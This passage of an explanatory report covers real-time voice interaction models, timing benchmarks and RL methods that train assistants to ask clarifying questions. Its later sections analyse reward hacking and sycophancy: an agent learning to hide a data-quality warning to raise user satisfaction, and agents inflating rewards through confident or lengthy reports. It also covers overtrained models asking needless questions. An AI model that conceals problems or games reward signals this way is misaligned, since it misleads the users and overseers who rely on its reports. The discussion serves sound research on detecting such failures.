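The detector also limits what people can ask for. "Interrupt me when I say something wrong" can't work if the model receives nothing until the speaker stops. "Tell me when I've written a bug" can't work either, because a bug on the screen makes no sound to trigger the detector. And since the model takes in nothing new while it generates a reply, the analyst can't adjust one that has already started and can only stop it and wait for another.

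### Thinking Machines' interaction model

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab previewed TML-Interaction-Small, a model that works without a turn detector:

1. The model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text.
2. It generates 200 milliseconds of its own output, which can be silence, then takes in the next 200 milliseconds of input.
3. Input and output go into one running sequence, so the model has a record of how long each silence lasted and who spoke over whom.
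4. When a request needs a search, tools or longer reasoning, this *interaction model* passes it to a slower *background model*, along with the whole conversation.
5. The interaction model goes on talking and listening while the background model works.
6. Results arrive as the background model produces them, and the interaction model brings them into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

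For example, the background model might finish calculating a refund total while the analyst is explaining which stores to leave out. The interaction model can wait until she has finished before giving her the total. Because the two models share their context, she doesn't have to explain the report twice.

The short cycle limits how large the model can be. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 12 billion of them at a time. The company's larger models are still too slow for live use. To save time, the model takes in audio and images with little preprocessing. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, this could make it worse at fine visual details such as text, which would matter if the analyst wanted it to read a chart. Continuous audio and video also fill the model's context quickly, so very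 long sessions remain difficult.

### One correction in both designs

Suppose a voice system is reading its plan to the analyst and has just said it will date refunds by when the money was returned. She interrupts, pauses to check the finance department's email, and then adds something. The system's turn detector waits for 0.6 seconds of silence. The timings here are invented.

| The analyst | Turn-based system | Interaction model |
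|---|---|---|
| Says "No, use the purchase date" (1.5 seconds) | The detector picks up her voice, and the harness stops the reply | Her words arrive in about eight chunks, and the model can stop talking after the first few |
| Pauses (1 second) | After 0.6 seconds, the harness sends her words to the model, which starts to answer | The model receives five chunks of silence and can keep waiting |
| Adds "and leave out online orders" (1.5 seconds) | The harness stops the new answer and waits for another silence | The model takes in the rest of the correction |
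| Waits for a reply | The model gets the second half as a new message and answers again | The model answers and passes the whole correction to the background model |

The turn-based system may still get the report right, since it has both halves by the end. Its early answer causes serious harm only if the system has already acted on the first half. The interaction model may also misjudge the pause, because it relies on what it learned in training about when people tend to continue.

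A quick reply also doesn't guarantee that the correction reaches work already under way. If the background model is halfway through a query that uses the old dates, the system has to stop it or change its instructions. Thinking Machines Lab writes that it has "just scratched the surface" of how background agents can work with the interaction model. In RealCLI, agents nearly always followed the latest instruction but often lost track of earlier ones, and faster replies wouldn't fix that.

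### What came before

Moshi, a 2024 speech model, already treated a conversation as parallel streams, so both sides could talk at once. Thinking Machines Lab describes Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat as smaller full-duplex models that don't need a turn detector and focus on speed rather than intelligence. It credits earlier systems, including MoshiRAG, with the idea of handing harder questions to a second model. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, had combined live speech and video in February.

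Combining these features in a much larger model was new. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, calls that model the largest of publicly known size to be trained specifically for live interaction. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026), published in June, describes a model of about 8 billion parameters whose developers had independently concluded that interactivity should come from the model. They kept it small so that more people could run and modify it.

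### What the timing tests measure

*FD-bench*, short for Full-Duplex-Bench, tests how a voice system handles the timing of a conversation. According to *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on another speech model, the first version covers four behaviours:

- waiting while the user pauses
- giving brief signs of attention, such as "mhm", while the user talks (*backchannels*)
- replying promptly when the user has finished
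- stopping and adapting when the user interrupts

One of its measures is the *takeover rate*, how often the system starts a turn. The rate should be low when the user pauses mid-turn and high after the user has finished. A system that starts talking after every half-second of silence would score very well after finished turns but very badly during pauses, so a researcher needs to measure both.

Version 1.5 covers the user's interruptions and backchannels, as well as speech that isn't meant for the system. If the analyst asks a colleague about lunch, the system should stay quiet. Version 3 adds tools. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which spoken requests contain pauses, hesitations and self-corrections, and the score depends on whether the system calls the right tools. This test is the closest to the analyst's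 correction.

In version 1.5, the system responds to recorded audio. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the recorded user can't react. If the system talks over her, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a real analyst might lose her train of thought.

Thinking Machines Lab built two further tests of its own:

- *TimeSpeak* tests whether a model can start speaking at times the user has set. In one example, the user asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds.
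- *CueSpeak* tests whether a model speaks at the right moment in response to what the user says. For example, it might have to supply the right word each time the user slips into another language. A model can get full marks only if it speaks while the user is still talking.

In both tests, a language model checks the content and the timing, and a response scores only if both are right.

The company also adapted three video benchmarks to test whether a model speaks up when it sees something. In *RepCount-A*, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud, and passes if its last count is off by no more than one. In *ProactiveVideoQA*, it gets a question at the start and has to answer when the video reveals the answer. In *Charades*, it says "start" and "stop" when someone begins and finishes an action. The score is the time the model's interval and the true interval share, divided by the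 total time they cover. If the action runs from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks seconds 12 to 22, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

### Fast replies and good answers

Thinking Machines Lab ran most of the comparisons itself. The table shows OpenAI's model at two reasoning settings and Google's at its lowest. Higher is better in every row except the first.

| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
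|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Handling interruptions and other speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Using tools correctly (FD-bench v3) | 68.0% with background model | 52.0% | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| Following instructions over several turns (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| Answering spoken questions about video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 54.7% |

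The interaction model replied fastest and was far ahead on FD-bench v1.5. On Audio MultiChallenge, it beat the models with little or no reasoning but scored 5.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its highest reasoning setting, which took more than four times as long to reply. Raising GPT-realtime-2.0 from minimal to highest reasoning added 10.9 points on that test and 0.45 seconds of delay. An analyst discussing a refund report would probably accept the delay for a better answer, though the delay could be a nuisance in live translation.

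Some of the strong results also depend on the background model. On BigBench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, almost the same as GPT-realtime-2.0 with high reasoning. The 0.40-second delay therefore doesn't measure how long the analyst would wait for an answer that needs the background model.

*Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, an online summary of the announcement, reports that on the company's own tests, TML-Interaction-Small scored 64.7 on TimeSpeak and 81.7 on CueSpeak, compared with 4.3 and 2.9 for OpenAI's model. But CueSpeak requires a model to speak at the same time as the user, which a turn-based system can't do. The result confirms that the two designs differ but doesn't show how much the difference matters to anyone's work.

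The video results were more modest. The interaction model's count was within one of the correct number in 35.4% of the RepCount-A videos, compared with 1.3% for OpenAI's model. On ProactiveVideoQA, it scored 33.5. A model that never responds scores 25, so the interaction model got only about 11% of the way from there to a perfect score. These abilities are new, but an analyst couldn't yet rely on the model to monitor her screen and flag mistakes.

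### Does interactivity have to be part of the model?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model should handle the timing of a conversation itself instead of relying on a turn detector. The company cites computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat hand-built solutions. A turn detector is hand-built and much less intelligent than the model that waits for it. If the model handles the timing, a better model should also be a better conversation partner.

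The alternative is a better harness. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* describes a product called Vocal Bridge, in which a live voice model passes hard questions to a separate reasoning model and works the results back into the conversation. A developer can combine any two models this way without training either. However, the system remains turn-based, and it can't reply faster than the voice model's supplier allows. (Vocal Bridge's investor, AI Fund, has the same founder as DeepLearning.AI.)

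Some of the abilities that Thinking Machines tests look easy to add to a harness. A timer could handle the breathing reminders in TimeSpeak, for example. Interrupting someone who says something false is much harder, because the software would have to understand each sentence as it arrives, and the developer would have to build a second listening model into the harness to do that.

OpenAI's experience supports both sides. It removed the turn detector from GPT-Live, its full-duplex system, so a company with a successful turn-based product also concluded that the model should control the timing. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than its GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. But Uberti and Malkani describe a lot of software around the new model. For example, when a conversation grows too long, the system shortens the record and prepares a second copy of the model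 with it while the first copy keeps talking. Another program divides the continuous conversation back into turns, because the ChatGPT display and some safety systems still need separate messages.

The best independent evidence comes from Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *DIVE*, a benchmark of 525 audio and video samples. It tests whether a system responds within the right period, such as after a mistake becomes visible but before it is too late to mention it. The main measure of timing is

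window response rate = responses that start on time / responses required

If a session requires 20 responses and the system gives 11 on time, three early and two late, and misses four, the on-time rate is 55%. In one of the six tasks, the user interrupts with a correction or a new constraint while the system is speaking, which closely matches the analyst's situation.

| System | Average over six tasks | When the user interrupts with new information |
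|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 53.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Aero-Realtime-4B | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| DuplexOmni | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.0% | 7.6% |

The last three are open models built to take in and produce speech continuously, and they did much worse than the commercial systems. The Decoder describes GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live as systems that use a harness to detect turns. So making interactivity part of the model isn't enough for good performance. Thinking Machines expects interactivity to improve with size, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 is small, so the result doesn't refute the company's position. Chen and colleagues didn't test TML-Interaction-Small.

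*DIVE* also seems to contradict the claim that no existing model could respond to events on video. GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded on time to 100% of the mistakes shown in one task. However, it is newer than the model Thinking Machines tested. The measure also counts any response in the right period, whatever its content, and leaves out moments when the system should have stayed silent, so a system that talks constantly could do well on it. Chen and colleagues scored the content separately and found that systems had particular trouble adapting an answer to new information while giving it.

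A fair test of the claim would compare two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one to interact continuously, give the other the best turn detector they could build, and let both use the same background model. None of these comparisons did that, so they can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of size and training.

Researchers also need to know how well people do on these tests. In *Omni-DuplexEval* (2026), four people took a similar live test, watching each video for the first time. They scored 92.8 when they had to speak up at the right moment and 70.8 when they had to describe events as they happened, so a model that scores 70 on live description may be about as good as a person.

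### Whether people get more done

None of these scores measure uplift. A system could reply in 0.4 seconds and still leave the analyst with the wrong report. She may also work better with text than with a voice that explains twelve charts, because she can reread and search text.

OpenAI found that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its older voice mode in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, including for flow and how it handled interruptions. The language-learning company Speak reported that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, which gave learners more time to think. This is an improvement for someone searching for a word in a foreign language. But the figure comes from a customer's early tests, which OpenAI published to promote the product, and it doesn't show that anyone learned more.

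The retail chain could find out by randomly assigning analysts to a turn-based or a full-duplex version of the same system, giving them all a correction to make halfway through, and measuring how long they took to get a correct report. A third group should type instead of speaking, because speech might slow down both of the other groups.

### Later releases and research grants

When Thinking Machines announced its model, Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* warned that the leading AI companies could release something similar. OpenAI released GPT-Live less than two months later, on July 8. OpenAI had probably started work before Thinking Machines' announcement, since its engineers wrote in early August that the work had taken six months. At launch, GPT-Live didn't support video or screen sharing, so the analyst couldn't have shown it a chart while talking to it. In September,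 OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 available to outside developers for $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of whatever model does the background work.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-Live-1.1, in October. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, the new versions did worse than the old ones in four areas of safety in OpenAI's tests, including mental health and emotional dependence on AI. OpenAI meant the update to make conversations more natural, but the report doesn't establish that this caused the decline. Emotional dependence is one of the harms Ibrahim and colleagues worry about, and a test of timing can't detect it.

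Thinking Machines had planned a limited preview of its interaction model within months and a wider release later in 2026. Its next major releases were different kinds of model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (July 2026) introduced a general model that others can download and modify, and mentioned the interaction system only as something the company had previewed. Inkling 2 Small, which followed in November, doesn't support audio, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

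The company has also offered to pay for outside research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published on May 19, promised several grants of $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for customising models. Applications closed on June 19. The call suggested four subjects:

- tests of live interaction through speech, video and other media
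- safety in live systems, such as detecting a dangerous request in time to respond
- visual explanations that help people understand complex work
- ways for people to follow and redirect agents during long tasks

Work on the first subject would address the biggest weakness in the company's own results, and the company asks for "independent, fair evaluations" in its call. Grant recipients would still take money from a company whose model their tests might rank, so they should publish their methods and let others run the tests. The company doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients. The fourth subject matters most to the analyst, whose agent may work for hours on something she can't describe fully at the start.

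## Training models to collaborate

A voice system that lets the analyst interrupt at any moment may still never ask her which date she means. Whether a model asks clarifying questions depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### Why models answer when they should ask

Developers often finish training a chat model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an online essay, points out that these raters judge each reply in isolation, so they never see what a question from the model would have led to.

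Suppose the analyst's request doesn't say which date to use for refunds, and a rater compares two replies. One is a finished report with twelve charts, and the other asks which date to use. The report looks more helpful, and the rater can't tell that its dates are wrong.

Scoring replies by task success doesn't solve this, because a question hasn't produced a result yet. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provided code immediately, but the code also changed the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Reply B was a question about what the user needed. A language model judging helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero on task success, since A's code was wrong and B contained none. B scored much higher than A only when the researchers simulated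 the next few turns and scored the result.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM trains a model on such simulations:

1. The model writes several candidate replies at some point in a conversation.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. It knows the user's goal, which the model in training doesn't.
3. The software scores the whole conversation, including the simulated turns.
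4. It does this three times for each reply and averages the scores. The average is the reply's *multiturn-aware reward*.
5. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely and replies with low rewards less likely.

The score for a conversation is

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final answer with a reference, for example by running tests on code. The second term penalises long conversations. Wu and colleagues set λ, the penalty per token, to 0.0005 for code and maths, so 1,000 tokens lower the score by half a point, and the penalty stops growing at one point, after 2,000 tokens. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

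Here is the analyst's case with invented averages:

| | Answer now | Ask about the date first |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Length penalty | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Interactivity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 0.50 | 1.15 |

Asking a question scores 0.65 higher than not asking. The better report adds 0.25, the interactivity score adds 0.50, and the extra length subtracts 0.10. Asking would still score 0.40 higher if the question made no difference to the report. There is a real risk of rewarding such questions, because the researchers' instructions for judging interactivity reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A judge that applies the word "relevant" strictly would reduce this risk somewhat.

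### What CollabLLM achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared the trained model to the original, with and without a prompt telling the original to ask questions. Simulated users worked with all three. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that kept learning from its own new conversations.

| | Original | Original, told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
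| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Documents: interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper describes this as an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains over the prompted model were 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The 4.0-point gain, in maths, amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200. Interactivity rose much more, but training had rewarded it directly.

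The simulated turns seem to matter. On the document task, a model trained with the same three-part score but without simulated turns did worse.

In the CollabLLM study, 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM rated their satisfaction 17.6% higher than those who used the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. Of the CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 67 people, and that gap is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce.

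The study is encouraging because the trained model helped real people, and its questions didn't slow them down overall. But participants graded their own documents, and nobody independent checked the quality. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, even if they would have stopped at a usable first draft. That requirement favours an assistant that is good at long conversations.

### Working out which turn mattered

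A conversation may contain one good question and nine ordinary replies. If training rewards all ten equally because the final code worked, the model is slow to learn which one helped. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The group includes researchers at Meta and is not the one that compared simulated customers with people.

They built a set of practice tasks called ColBench, with two kinds of work:

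- In *backend programming*, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to find out the details. The simulated user can see the correct code but answers only in words. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.
- In *frontend design*, the agent writes a web page. The simulated user compares it with a target page and describes the differences. The score measures how similar the two pages look.

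ColBench has more than 10,000 training tasks of each kind. GPT-4o succeeded 16.2% of the time when it had to write the function immediately and 40.4% of the time when it could talk to the simulated user first.

SWEET-RL trains a second model, the *critic*, to score each turn. The critic sees the correct solution, which the agent never does. It learns from pairs of past conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. Leaving out a scaling constant, it estimates the chance that the first conversation of a pair was the better one as

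P = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the turn scores in each conversation. If the sums are 2 and 0, P is 88%. Training adjusts the turn scores until P is high for the conversations that really did go better.

The agent then writes 16 possible replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. Training makes replies in the top half more likely and those in the bottom half less likely. This stage needs no new conversations.

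| Llama-3.1-8B | Functions that passed all ten tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% |
| Trained by comparing whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic can't see the solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL raised a small model to GPT-4o's level, but only because the critic could see the solution. This limits the method to tasks with a known answer. A developer could train on old refund reports that the finance department has approved, but not on questions nobody has answered. All the users were simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether real people would tolerate ten rounds of questions.

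### Rewarding a question only if it helps

The most direct way to decide whether a question is worth asking is to try both options. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, do this in simulation. They stop the agent at some point, then let it finish the task several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. They define

value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

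Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. It picks the right one in eight of ten runs if it first asks when the user must arrive, and in five of ten if it doesn't. The question is worth 0.3, the difference between the two success rates. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something new about her, but it is worth nothing here because both flights are on the same airline.

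This example shows how CLEAT's signal differs from *information gain*, which measures how much an answer reveals about what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a variant called counterfactual information gain to train models to ask clarifying questions.

The value of a question also changes during training. An agent that learns to find the arrival deadline in the user's calendar no longer needs to ask about it. Asking may become more useful, though, if the agent gets better at using answers. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring new pairs as the agent improves, and use the results to train both the agent and a small *controller* that predicts each question's value. When the agent is in use, the controller makes it ask the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

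With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its largest lead over the best alternative was 13.2 points, on a travel task.

A threshold of zero is too low if the score doesn't count a person's time, and CLEAT counts that time only where the benchmark does. Under the assumptions made earlier for the refund report, a question would be worth the analyst's time only if it raised the chance of a correct report by at least about eight percentage points.

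| Method | What training rewards | Cost of asking a question |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Success, brevity and interactivity over the next few simulated turns | Length penalty, up to a limit |
| SWEET-RL | A high score for the turn from a critic that knows the solution | None, up to ten rounds |
| CLEAT | A better result than the agent would have reached without the question | Only if the benchmark sets one |

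These three projects trained models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading systems. SWEET-RL also improved the largest of these models, whose success rate on the programming tasks rose from 35.0% to 45.6%. Leading models may already have learned some of the same behaviour, which would leave less to gain.

### Asking too much

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. The model had trained only on coding conversations.

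| | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Training more than tripled the rate of useful questions and nearly tripled the rate of needless ones. If a guess on an unclear request takes up 18 minutes of the analyst's time and answering a question takes five, as assumed earlier, CollabLLM would save her time only if more than about 16% of her requests were unclear.

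People in the user study noticed the problem too. One complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The original model, when prompted to ask questions, was worse, and one participant said it asked "the same questions over and over".

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) argues that CollabLLM relies largely on surface-level patterns of behaviour, and that a model should decide whether to ask as part of its reasoning. The needless questions fit that criticism, but a simpler possible explanation is that the training reward included a term for interactivity. A developer could test this by removing that term and training again.

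### Learning the simulated user's habits

Simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people, and a model that trains with them may learn to depend on that cooperation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

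The researchers scored the assistants with both simulators. Then 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-player (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the simulator based on real messages (0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
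| Comparisons won against the untrained assistant, with people | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested with that simulator and by 12 points with the other simulator, but made no detectable difference with people. A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would have reported a large improvement.

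Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player on a benchmark of real requests. Giving it a personality and a real opening message helped, but it still did worse than the simulator based on real messages. Using a larger model to play the role didn't significantly help.

CollabLLM also trained with a role-player, and people did prefer the resulting model. Role-players can therefore be useful in training, but the two projects used different models and rewards, and a developer can't assume that gains with a role-player will carry over to people.

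*LOGIGEN* (2026), a project that trains customer-service agents, shows how an agent can overfit to a simulated user during training. One agent trained with a simulated user whose wording hardly varied, and another trained with a more varied user. The first agent earned higher rewards throughout training. But when a different model played the customer, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent eventually did better with the unfamiliar customer.

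Better user simulators may reduce the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic kinds of behaviour. Agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, in tests with each of nine unfamiliar models playing the user. Because these test users were also simulated, the result still needs to be tested with people.

### Pleasing the user at the expense of the result

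Suppose a developer trains an agent on the sum of task success and user satisfaction, each scored from 0 to 1. A refund report with a warning that three stores' records are incomplete might score 0.9 for success and 0.5 for satisfaction. A tidier report without the warning might score 0.6 and 0.95. The totals are 1.4 and 1.55, so training would teach the agent to hide the problem.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users who agree with a model's mistakes can teach it to seek approval instead of completing the task. The experiments here offer only indirect evidence that this happens. People preferred Suh and colleagues' better assistant more often, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness didn't change significantly on the benchmark of real requests. Training therefore made the assistant more pleasant to work with, apparently without changing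 its accuracy.

Language-model judges carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues found that a reply's length and format easily skewed an untrained judge's assessments, even when the judge had the correct solution. If such a judge supplies the reward, an agent can get a higher reward by making its reports look thorough.

In the CollabLLM study, however, one participant criticised the original model, not the trained one, for agreeing with "pretty much everything". Training a model to ask questions may make it less likely to agree with bad ideas, but neither user study tested this by having participants propose something wrong.

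### Checking a measure before training on it

Developers could avoid simulated users by training on logs of real work, for example by rewarding an agent when people accept what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues say developers need to know that a signal from the logs measures what they claim before they optimise for it.

Suppose the company behind the analyst's agent wants to reward reports that users accept without a correction. It could check that signal like this:

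1. *State what the signal stands for.* Here, acceptance should mean that the report is correct.
2. *Measure the real outcome separately.* Experts recheck a random sample of accepted and corrected reports, without knowing which are which.
3. *Compare several agents on similar work.* If the agent with the highest acceptance rate doesn't produce the most correct reports, the signal can't be used to choose between agents, let alone train them.
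4. *Try to cheat.* Give some analysts reports with planted errors and a confident summary, and others the same reports with a plain one. If the confident summary raises acceptance, an agent could learn to write that way instead of getting the dates right.
5. *Train for a short time and measure again with new people.* A signal that was accurate before training can stop being accurate once an agent has learned to raise it.

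The last step matters even if the signal passes the others. The company might see something like this (the figures are invented):

| Training steps | Reports accepted without a correction | Reports correct when experts recheck them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 80% |
| 300 | 90% | 87% |
| 600 | 95% | 78% |

The company should keep the version from step 300, even though the acceptance rate kept rising after that. Experts would have to recheck about 276 reports from each version to tell 87% from 78% reliably, so the company could do this only a few times during training. Between those checks, it could test the agent with simulated users not used in training. In Suh and colleagues' study, such tests gave an early warning that an assistant's gains wouldn't carry over to people.

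If the signal fails, the company can still improve the agent without training on it. Kulveit and colleagues mention changing the software around the model as one alternative. For the refund report, that software could require the agent to confirm the date column before it runs the first query.
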